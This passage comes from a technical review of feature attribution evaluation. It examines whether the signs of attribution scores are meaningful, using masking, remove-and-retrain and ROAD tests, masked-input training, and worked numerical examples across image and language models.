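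The last two columns complicate the case for training on masked images. Signed Integrated Gradients beat the absolute version even in the ordinary network, and fine-tuning widened the gap because the absolute version got worse. The signed version hardly changed, whereas in Brocki and Chung's pixel tests the training greatly improved the signed scores. One blank patch in a photograph probably disturbs an ordinary network much less than thousands of grey dots do, so the training would have less to correct.

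Signed Integrated Gradients also scored higher than the absolute version (0.587 against 0.523) on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures. The test on this set deletes whole body parts from the birds.

### Why the best result is only 0.25

The highest correlation for any method that works on any network was low, at 0.255. Grad-CAM, which sets negative totals to zero, reached 0.236, so a map with no negative scores can rank the patches almost as well as the best signed map.

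Integrated Gradients also did better with a noise reference than with zeros, even though the test replaced deleted patches with zeros. A zero reference would give a perfect ranking in a linear model, but in a ResNet-50 other errors evidently matter more than a mismatch between the reference and the fill.

BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797. It classifies small regions of the image separately and averages their evidence, so deleting a patch affects only the evidence from regions that overlap it, much as in a linear model. This suggests that ordinary networks score low largely because of interactions between distant parts of the image, and not because the test is impossible to pass. BagNet-33 is less accurate than ordinary networks, however, at 68.4 per cent after fine-tuning. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, also designed to be explainable, kept an accuracy of 75.8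 per cent but scored only 0.314.

Results for ordinary networks fit the same explanation. Most attribution methods did worse as ResNet depth increased from 18 to 152 layers, and worse on a wider ResNet-50 than on the standard one. Ancona and colleagues had similarly found good predictions on small networks and poor ones on Inception V3.

Nearly every method also did worse when it explained the probability instead of the logit, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that scores for the logit are preferable. But the formula measures drops in the logit, so it can penalise a correct score for the probability. For example, the pointed ears should have a negative score for the probability of "cat", but this test would count that sign as wrong. A fair comparison would test scores for the probability against drops in the probability.

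### Fixed and recomputed maps

The earlier preference for absolute values came from tests that delete parts of the image until most of it is gone. Hesse and colleagues ran such a test on an ordinary ResNet-50, in 32 steps. When they computed one map from the complete image and used it for every step, absolute values again did better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.264 with absolute values and 0.162 with signs (higher is better). When they recomputed the map after every step, the signed versions of gradient times input and of Integrated Gradients with either reference improved and became the best methods in the comparison.

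Their tentative explanation is the distance between the image a map describes and the image the network is given. A fixed map describes the complete image, but by the end of the test the network is given an almost empty one. As that distance grows, the size of a score seems to stay useful for longer than its sign. A recomputed map is never more than one step out of date, and the single-patch test leaves fifteen-sixteenths of the image in place.

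In the model f = a + b − 1.5ab, where a and b are duplicate features, deleting one feature can make the sign of the other's original score wrong. At (1, 1) the output is 0.5, and gradient times input gives each feature −0.5. The negative sign is correct for the first deletion, because setting a to zero raises the output to 1. But b's score is now +1, and deleting b as well lowers the output to 0. The original map had the wrong sign for this second deletion, though it correctly showed that b mattered.

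Deleting a single feature can therefore make another feature's sign invalid if the two interact strongly. For photographs, the single-patch results suggest that the signs of Integrated Gradients scores still carry information when a sixteenth of the image is missing. The experiments don't show how much of the image must be missing before the signs stop being informative, and that amount is likely to differ between networks.

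Distance can't be the whole explanation. Brocki and Chung used fixed maps, yet after masked training their signed scores did much better than the unsigned ones over long masking curves. Signs may stay informative for longer in a network that responds normally to masked images. Recomputing the scores also helps because, at each step, the method can pick the pixels whose removal would now lower the logit most. In an ordinary network this resembles the search for an adversarial example, which suits signed scores better than absolute ones.

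### Masked words and the random seed

Many language models have a special mask token that stands for a missing word, which makes it a natural fill value for text. But an ordinary classifier may never have seen that token during fine-tuning. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves just the mask token. The training data contain no such input, so the network's prediction depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings.

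The sign of an occlusion score can then depend on the random seed. Suppose two networks trained with different seeds both give the word "decent" a 0.6 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. The word's score is +0.1 in the first network and −0.2 in the second. Each sign correctly describes its own network, but the difference is unrelated to what either network learned about "decent". Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data.

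Their remedy is to add a masked copy of every text to the training batch, with the same label and only 5 to 50 per cent of the words kept. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but it made the networks much more robust to missing words and helped more than choosing a better fill for those words. But their explanations are sets of words to keep rather than signed scores, so the experiments don't compare signs with absolute values.

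### Signed scores in masked language models

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do make that comparison in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, on 16 classification datasets. They masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch. This masking did not reduce performance on unmasked texts.

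They then masked the highest-scoring tenth of the words, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every word was masked. The result is the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method. A larger area means that masking the words chosen by the method lowered performance more, and a negative area means that it lowered performance less than random masking did. The table gives the results, in per cent, for four datasets with the smaller of two RoBERTa models. Leave-one-out is the occlusion score for single words.

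| Dataset | Leave-one-out, signed | Absolute | Integrated Gradients, signed | Absolute | Gradient times input, signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film review sentences) | 51.6 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 26.3 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 3.0 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial stories) | 40.2 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 52.0 | 17.0 | 8.1 | 8.7 | −2.4 | 8.0 |

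Signed leave-one-out beat its absolute version on all 16 datasets, and signed Integrated Gradients did so on all but CoLA. Signed gradient times input lost to its absolute version on all 16. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input differed in the same way in the patch test. Both methods use zero as the reference here, so the reference can't explain the difference. The slope at the actual word is probably a poor predictor of the effect of replacing the word altogether, and averaging the slope over 20 points between the word and zero improves the prediction.

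Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether the comparison is fair, since masking words by signed score can push the network towards the wrong label. In "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful", masking "wonderful" leaves "thin", and the network may then classify the review as negative. An absolute ranking might mask both words early, leaving the network little evidence for either label.

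This advantage is evidence that the signs mean something. On SST2, signed leave-one-out reached 171 per cent of the area that a method would get if its first step reduced the network to guessing. The network must therefore have done worse than guessing for part of the test, so the words still in place must have counted against the correct label, as their low scores indicated.

This test favors leave-one-out, because both the method and the test mask words. When its scores are recomputed at each step, leave-one-out amounts to a greedy search for the most damaging words. The success of Integrated Gradients is more informative, since that method never uses the mask token. But its scores were also recomputed at every step, so the results support using the sign to choose the next tenth of the words to mask and provide little evidence about a single map of the complete text.

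Madsen and colleagues also addressed a worry about Brocki and Chung's test, that masks based on attribution scores might leave unusual patterns that random training masks never contain. They compared the network's internal activations on texts masked by each attribution method with those on randomly masked texts. A statistical test found almost no evidence that the attribution-masked texts were out of distribution for the fine-tuned networks, although such a test can't prove that they were in distribution. The researchers didn't compare masked fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider masking tests invalid without masked training, so the experiment can't show how much masked training improved the signs.

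### Random removals from a prompt

With large language models, researchers usually explain the probability of a whole response by scoring the parts of the prompt. A prompt with one sentence missing is still fairly ordinary text, so removing a sentence should cause fewer artifacts than blanking pixels.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use two tests in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. The top-k drop measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring parts are removed, so it doesn't test negative scores. For the linear datamodeling score, they remove random sets of parts many times and compute the rank correlation between the response's probability and the summed scores of the remaining parts.

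The second test can detect some sign errors that Sensitivity-n misses. Suppose two sentences have correct scores of +2 and −1. The predicted values are −1 with only the second sentence, 0 with neither, 1 with both and 2 with only the first. Adding 3 to each score makes the second score positive and changes these predictions to 2, 0, 7 and 5. Their order is now wrong, so the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.6. The datamodeling score can detect such a shift as long as the random removals leave different numbers of sentences.

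An attribution score describes a text's effect on the response, not whether the text supports it, so a high score still doesn't mean that the model's answer is based on the highest-scoring text. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage supporting the answer can score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training, because removing the passage then changes little. Both tests above also rely on removal, so the near-zero score would count as correct under them.

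### Deletion tests that hide counter-evidence

DeltaTrace, a recent method for signed scores, divides up the effect of masking part of a prompt. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every word to be explained. At each operation with one input, the method replaces the usual derivative with the slope between the two runs:

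(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a is the operation's input and h is its output. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the masked and original runs. When two changing quantities multiply each other, each gets half of their joint effect. The token scores then sum exactly to the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs.

Liang and colleagues masked tokens in descending order of signed score on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. DeltaTrace had a smaller area under the curve than six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method. This is good evidence for DeltaTrace's ordering of the highest-scoring tokens.

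The test provides almost no evidence about negative scores because of how it processes the curve. It rescales the log-probability to 1 for the full prompt and 0 for the fully masked one, clips values outside that range, and prevents the curve from rising. In the four-pixel model, where highest-first masking takes the output from 2 to −2, −4, −3 and 0, the processed curve is 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. This removes both the fall below zero and the recovery as the negative pixels are masked. A method that wrongly gave those two pixels scores of zero would get the same curve. Liang and colleagues' second measure sets all negative scores to zero before it starts.

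*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that reason about images and text, uses similar one-way curves and orders tokens by absolute score. In the four-pixel model, ordering by absolute score gives the same processed curve as ordering by signed score, so such a test could not show which order was better.

### What negative scores look like in language models

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that about half of all prompt tokens had negative Integrated Gradients scores, across 2.44 million scored tokens. In all five models, the tokens with the most negative scores were mostly punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "of". Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to come from pure noise, but it doesn't by itself show that deleting a comma would make the predicted answer more likely.

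The same study uses only positive scores to calculate what share of the attribution falls on a claim to authority in the prompt. Including negative scores can bring the denominator close to zero, which makes the share unstable. The positive-only share gave statistically significant results in 57 of 75 configurations, compared with 31 when both signs were included. This is a practical reason to drop the negative scores, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

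*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients scores with the measured effects of removing tokens, for two language models and ten examples each. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most scores are close to zero, where noise has more influence. Noise can also reverse the signs of small scores more easily.

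The choice of output also matters for language models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared rankings of the prompt tokens when explaining the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same output token. The rank correlations were 0.47 to 0.62, with the lowest between the log-probability and the probability. At a single input, the gradients of these two differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every prompt token, so they give the same signs and the same ranking. The disagreement must therefore come from a method that combines gradients at several inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, or from some other step in the calculation.

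Signs also transfer poorly from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether an open language model can explain a closed one. It removes sentences from yes-or-no questions and compares the resulting changes inside different models. The size of the change in one model predicted its size in another well, with an r² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). The direction of the change, towards "yes" or "no", agreed much less, with an r² of 0.20. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered a related measure of agreement in direction from 0.201 to 0.019. Someone who uses an open model as a stand-in can therefore put more trust in how much a sentence matters than in which answer it favours.

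## Retraining after the top-scored features are removed

Brocki and Chung, Hesse and colleagues, and Madsen and colleagues each trained networks on random masks and used the same network to test every attribution method. An older test trains new networks for each method on images masked according to that method's scores. In that test, several signed methods did worse than random guessing, and squaring their scores helped.

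### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest scores.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the masked training images.
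4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.

If the scores pick out the informative pixels, a network retrained without the top-scored pixels should do badly. Without retraining, accuracy could fall sharply just because masked images differ from the training images. With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. A network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent on complete images.

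Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet, Food101 and a set of bird photographs, training five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random, and usually did worse. SquareGrad and VarGrad, which discard the sign, did far better. An appendix reports the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet. A better method gives lower accuracy when the top pixels are removed and higher accuracy when they are kept.

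| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SquareGrad | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

Integrated Gradients did almost 5 points worse than random removal in the first test and almost 7 points better in the second. In the second test, SquareGrad was no better than random and VarGrad was much worse. Hooker and colleagues gave this test little weight because it separated the methods less clearly.

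Other researchers took the ROAR results as evidence against particular methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeats the test on CIFAR-10 and concludes that Integrated Gradients is poor at highlighting features that contribute strongly, even though it satisfies completeness.

Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks pixels in the same order as absolute values do. All three improved to slightly better than random. Guided Backpropagation improved by 8.4 points with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. They concluded that the size of a score may indicate a feature's importance far better than its sign does, and that negative scores may matter as much as positive ones.

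These results could occur even if the signs are correct. Removing 90 per cent of the pixels, highest scores first, leaves those with the most negative scores, not those with scores closest to zero. If the remaining pixels are strong evidence against the prediction, a new network can learn from them.

### The Sign issue

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this the "Sign issue". It concerns what they call secondary evidence, meaning features that carry some information about one class but more about a rival class.

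A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 images from ten equally common classes, including trucks and cars. Wheels are visible in 42 truck images, 98 car images and no others, so 30 per cent of the images with wheels show trucks and 70 per cent show cars. Once the rest of a picture has ruled out the other eight classes, a wheel favours "car" over "truck". The wheel can therefore get a positive score in a picture of a car and a negative one in a picture of a truck, much as the pointed ears lowered the probability of "cat".

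ROAR then deletes the wheels from the cars and leaves them on the trucks. In the masked images, any remaining wheel is a sure sign of a truck:

| | Original images | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Images with wheels | 42 trucks, 98 cars | 42 trucks |
| Chance that an image with wheels shows a truck | 30% | 100% |
| Information that wheels give about "truck" | 0.039 bits | 0.153 bits |

The last row is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing whether wheels are visible reduces the uncertainty about whether the image shows a truck:

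I(wheels; truck) = H(truck) − H(truck | wheels)

H(truck) is 0.469 bits in both cases, because deletion does not change the labels. The remaining uncertainty, H(truck | wheels), falls from 0.430 to 0.316 bits. Cai and colleagues prove that highest-first deletion always increases the information in secondary evidence in this way.

The theorem is too general because its proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when the deletion affects a small share of the images. Suppose there are 100 trucks, 100 cars and 100 boats, with wheels visible on every car and on three trucks. In the original images, the absence of wheels rules out a car, which gives 0.197 bits of information about "truck". After deletion, any image with a wheel must show a truck, but the information falls to 0.016 bits because only three images have one. Deletion can make negative features more informative, as in the first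 example, but it does not always do so.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) left retraining out of its 21 benchmark measures because retraining can give misleading results. Its tests mask features without retraining the model, and one of them keeps the features with the highest positive scores and never keeps one with a negative score.

### Keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring features and retraining on those. They compared this test with ROAR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10 (another set of small photographs), using a different network for each dataset and averaging over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. On complete images, the networks reached 99.0, 94.4 and 80.9 per cent, respectively.

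| Data | Test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top 90% removed | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Top 10% kept | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top 90% removed | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top 10% kept | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | Top 90% removed | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10 | Top 10% kept | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

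All three methods again did worse than random under ROAR. When the top-scored pixels were kept instead, Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset. Cai and colleagues had expected this because the method uses a reference input.

They suggest checking the signs by comparing the two tests, since the pixels with the most positive scores should support the right answer better than those with the most negative scores. Reversing every sign would swap the two results, because the top tenth would become the bottom tenth. The gap between the results therefore measures how much the direction of the scores matters.

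For Integrated Gradients, the gap is 2.0 points on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL10. For the plain gradient, it is 5.5 points on MNIST but slightly negative on both sets of photographs. The plain gradient's results fit the colour argument against reading a gradient's sign in photographs, which Smilkov and colleagues said does not apply to MNIST. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results, the gap for Integrated Gradients is 2.2 points.

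Cai and colleagues also mention a gap of over 20 points for Integrated Gradients, in the caption to a photograph of a kite, but none of their results for full retraining shows a gap that large. In the same caption, they write that removing pixels by size gave an accuracy 6 points lower than removing them at random. That matches their ImageNet results for a version of the test that needs less computation, so the larger gap may come from that version too.

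High accuracy after highest-first removal is weak evidence that the signs are right. If the scores had the right sizes but random signs, the most negative tenth of pixels would still have large scores, and the new network could learn as much from them as from the most positive tenth. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients beat random selection by 18 points with its most negative pixels and by 20 with its most positive ones. Most of that advantage comes from finding informative pixels, and only the 2-point difference depends on direction. Even a large difference would be compatible with many wrong signs, as is a rise in a masking curve.

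### Retraining only the last layer

ROAR takes a lot of computation because it needs scores for the whole training set and a new network for each combination of attribution method and share of removed pixels. Cai and colleagues' fastest alternative starts from the original network, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer on a tenth of the images for a tenth of the usual time, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

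They used it for two tests. One keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores, and the other removes the pixels with the highest absolute scores. The second test removes strong evidence both for and against the prediction, so the question of sign does not arise. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Integrated Gradients with a tenth of the pixels remaining.

| Data and network | Random | Top 10% kept, by signed score | Top 90% removed, by size |
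|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 32.9 | 96.5 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19.1 | 31.6 | 19.7 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | 15.3 | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | 8.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

On MNIST, removing pixels by the size of their scores reduced the network's accuracy to what it would get by answering "1" for every test image. On CIFAR-10, it did no more damage than random removal, although the same method's top-scoring pixels were clearly useful, possibly because images often repeat the same information. If the network relies on one of two redundant features, the other gets a small score and is not removed.

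Integrated Gradients failed on the Swin transformer, which processes image patches within small windows. With half the pixels remaining, accuracy was 52.0 per cent when the top half by signed score was kept, 48.0 per cent when pixels were removed by size, and 45.4 per cent when they were removed at random. Averaged over all shares of removed pixels, the difference between keeping by signed score and removing by size was 3.3 points, compared with 21.5 on the ResNet-50.

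Wrong signs alone cannot explain this failure, because removing features by the size of their scores ignores sign and still did little better than removing them at random. Cai and colleagues show examples in which Integrated Gradients gave high scores to uninformative parts of the image. They suggest two causes. The output may be almost flat along much of the path from the reference to the image, so averaging the gradients adds little. Or opposing effects may cancel along the path, as they do for f = (a − b)². Adding noise to the points on the path raised the difference to 30.1 points, the same as on the ResNet-50. This fits the second cause, since noise moves the points off the straight line, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two causes.

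### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the position of the masked pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so ROAR blanks them out. The retrained network can predict "left" whenever the blank area is on the left. Its accuracy therefore stays high, which ROAR counts against the attribution method.

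They split the information that a masked image x′ carries about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third subtracts the information the mask would add to the masked image. With a constant fill value, the mask can be recovered from the masked image, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information counts almost in full.

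On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent for some masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on complete images. Masking also makes the wheels in the first example informative, because whether an image loses its wheels depends on its class.

Keeping the top pixels does not solve this problem. A mask that reveals the class makes a method look worse under ROAR, where high accuracy counts against the method, but better in the test Cai and colleagues prefer. In an extreme case, a method could give its highest scores to a different corner of the image for each of four classes. A network trained on the kept pixels could then identify the class from which corner was kept, although the scores would be useless as explanations.

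Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, makes the mask harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Solving the equations for all missing pixels together fills larger gaps.

Eight attribution methods were ranked by removing the highest-scored features first, and again by removing the lowest-scored first. When the removed features were replaced with a constant and the network was retrained, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Among four related methods, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst in highest-first order and the best in lowest-first order with the constant fill, but the best in both with the new fill.

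The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves about 99 per cent of the computing time. This also avoids the reversal in the wheel example, because a network that is never retrained cannot learn that wheels now mean "truck". Researchers still use ROAD for this purpose, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

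The shape of a mask affects the result in other ways besides leakage. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps before masking. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network.

Compact masks seem to be the reason. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71.0 per cent accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, and 28.2 per cent when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, but a missing rectangle can remove the whole bird.

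This bias probably hurts signed scores. When signs alternate between neighbouring pixels, highest-first removal takes some pixels of an object and leaves others beside them. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SquareGrad and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of the advantage of the two unsigned methods may therefore come from the shape of their masks. Random pixels are also easier to beat than a random block, so doing better than random is weaker evidence for a method than it seems.

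### Information in the data and reliance by the model

Even without these problems, ROAR would measure how much information the remaining pixels contain, which can differ from how much the original network relied on the removed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which the objects at the centre and the objects at the edge each determined the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A correct attribution method would therefore score the central objects zero. ROAR would not remove them, and a new network could learn to use them, so the correct method would appear to have missed something important.

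The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR show the opposite case. There are 16 features, and only the first four carry information about the class, which depends on whether z is positive:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here a is non-zero only for the four informative features, η is a disturbance that affects all 16 features with different strengths d, and ε is independent noise. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as proof that ROAR correctly identifies a bad ranking.

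The ranking is a poor guide to how informative each feature is by itself. But the 12 features are suppressor variables, like the noise channel in the brain-imaging example, and the original model uses them to subtract the disturbance. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. The quick fall in performance without retraining therefore partly reflects the original model's use of the 12 features, and ROAR hides that fall by retraining the model.

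Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw the same distinction for Shapley values and argue that the right choice depends on the application. Their examples are credit risk and biological discovery. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan needs to know what the model relies on, whereas a biologist may care more about which genes carry information about a disease, whether or not a particular model uses them.

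Judging the sign of an attribution score requires knowing how the original network relies on the feature. In that network, a wheel on a truck counts against "truck", so a negative score is correct. After retraining, the same wheel identifies the image as a truck, so the retrained network's success doesn't show whether the original sign was right. Retraining only the last layer keeps the network closer to the original, but that layer can still learn to treat a leftover wheel as evidence for "truck". Random masks, such as those in feature perturbation augmentation, avoid this reversal because they remove wheels from cars and trucks equally often.

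## Whether training on masked inputs reveals the signs or changes them

Training on randomly masked images produces a different network from the one somebody wanted to explain, even though random masks do not teach it that a leftover wheel means "truck". The difference matters because signed scores beat unsigned ones by a wide margin in Brocki and Chung's networks after masked training, whereas Integrated Gradients had done better without its signs before it. The ordinary network's signs may have been informative all along, and masking artifacts may have made the test unreliable. Alternatively, training may have made the output respond more smoothly to missing pixels, so that attribution methods found the signs easier to get right.

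Training on masked inputs would justify reading the signs on an ordinary network only if it reveals signs that were already there. If it changes the network instead, the changed network's signs may be trustworthy, but that wouldn't show that an ordinary network's are. Brocki and Chung favour the first explanation. They hypothesise that artifacts lowered the ordinary network's logit even while masking removed counter-evidence. But they always computed the scores and measured the effect of masking on the same network, so a change in the network would have affected both.

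### What a cost per pixel can and cannot hide

A calculation that is not in Brocki and Chung's analysis narrows the possibilities. As the four-pixel model showed, a fixed extra drop in the network's output for every masked pixel lowers both masking curves equally, so it can hide the early rise in the lowest-first curve but cannot shrink the area between the curves. The same is true if later pixels cause larger extra drops than earlier ones, as long as the total extra drop depends only on how many pixels are masked.

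An artifact might also weaken the network's response to the remaining pixels. Suppose it multiplies the gap between the curves after k pixels by some factor between 0 and 1. The areas for signed and unsigned scores would both shrink, but the unsigned area could not become the larger one if the scores were right and the pixels acted separately. This is because a correct signed ranking puts the k highest contributions at one end and the k lowest at the other, so no other ranking gives a wider gap at any step. Brocki and Chung divide their curves by the complete image's logit, but a change in that logit could not reverse the order of the areas either, since it would scale both by the same factor.

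Yet unsigned Integrated Gradients beat the signed version in the ordinary networks on all three datasets. Either the artifacts depended on which pixels were masked, or the signed scores described the ordinary network less accurately than the retrained one.

The four-pixel model, with scores of +4, +2, −1 and −3, shows that artifacts alone could make a pixel with a negative score appear to have a positive one. Suppose that masking a pixel has only a fifth of its proper effect but also disturbs the network, most strongly where the network is most sensitive, and that this disturbance lowers the output by the full size of the pixel's score. Masking the +4 pixel then lowers the output by 0.8 + 4 = 4.8. Masking the −3 pixel, which should raise the output by 3, lowers it by 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

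| | Area, signed | Area, unsigned | Output after masking the −3 pixel (2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the artifact | 8.8 | 12 | −0.4 |
| Without the artifact | 24 | 10 | 5 |

The signs are the same and correct in both rows, but the unsigned ranking does better in the first and worse in the second, and the early rise appears only in the second. The sizes of the two effects are invented, so experiments are needed to show whether real artifacts behave like this.

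### Crossword puzzles and black patches

There is good evidence that masking artifacts do more than lower a network's output by a fixed amount. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-pixel-wide patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions drifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. It seems to have treated the black squares as part of the picture.

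Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's predictions had little to do with the original class. This is consistent with an artifact that weakens the network's response to whatever is still visible. However, Jain and colleagues masked patches and recorded the predicted class, while Brocki and Chung masked single pixels and tracked one logit. A prediction can change from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle" because the "crossword puzzle" logit rises, even if the "flatworm" logit does not fall.

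Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they can leave patches out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when they skip the missing patches. Jain and colleagues also retrained both kinds of network with half the patches removed. The ResNet then changed its prediction much less often when patches were missing, while the transformer behaved almost as before.

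They then removed the patches with the highest LIME scores and counted how often the prediction changed. For each network, they compared its own scores with those from a copy trained from another random seed, those from the other architecture, and random scores. On the ordinary ResNet, removing patches changed the prediction about equally often with all four sets of scores. On the ordinary transformer, the prediction changed most often with its own scores, followed by those from the other seed, while scores from the other architecture and random scores had little effect.

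The transformer result supports the idea behind hidden signs because it shows that an ordinary network can have informative scores and a test with small artifacts can detect them. After masked training, the ResNet's own scores also came out ahead, but this is harder to interpret because LIME itself masks patches, so the training may have improved the scores as well as the test. On the ordinary ResNet, switching between eight fill colours changed LIME's top patches almost as much as picking them at random would have. The test also removed only the highest-scoring patches, so it did not cover negative scores.

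Jain and colleagues warn that a retrained network is a stand-in for the original, and that conclusions about one might not hold for the other.

### How random masking weakens interactions

The changed-network explanation has a plausible mechanism. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, analyse input dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training, much like the scattered dots in feature perturbation augmentation. Suppose each feature is zeroed with probability p, and consider the part of a function that multiplies k features together. It survives only if all k features do, so averaging over the masks multiplies it by:

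(1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, the effect of a single feature keeps half its size, but a product of four features keeps only a sixteenth. The averaged function is therefore closer to a sum of single-feature effects.

Training on masked inputs can reverse the sign of an attribution score. In the model of two duplicate features, f = a + b − 1.5ab, gradient times input and occlusion with a zero both give each feature −0.5 at the input (1, 1). Averaging f over masks that zero each feature independently with probability p = 0.5 gives 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.375ab, for which both methods give each feature +0.125 at the same input. A network that had learned this averaged function would pass a masking test with positive signs, although negative signs were correct for the original. With lighter masking, at p = 0.2, the sign stays negative because each feature's score is 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16.

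A network trained on masked inputs may not learn the averaged function. If it is flexible enough, it could recognise a complete image and respond as it would have without masked training, and half of Brocki and Chung's training batches were complete. Lengerich and colleagues argue that more data cannot remove the bias that input dropout introduces, but their theorem concerns the average output of a fixed function on masked inputs, not what a network learns from them.

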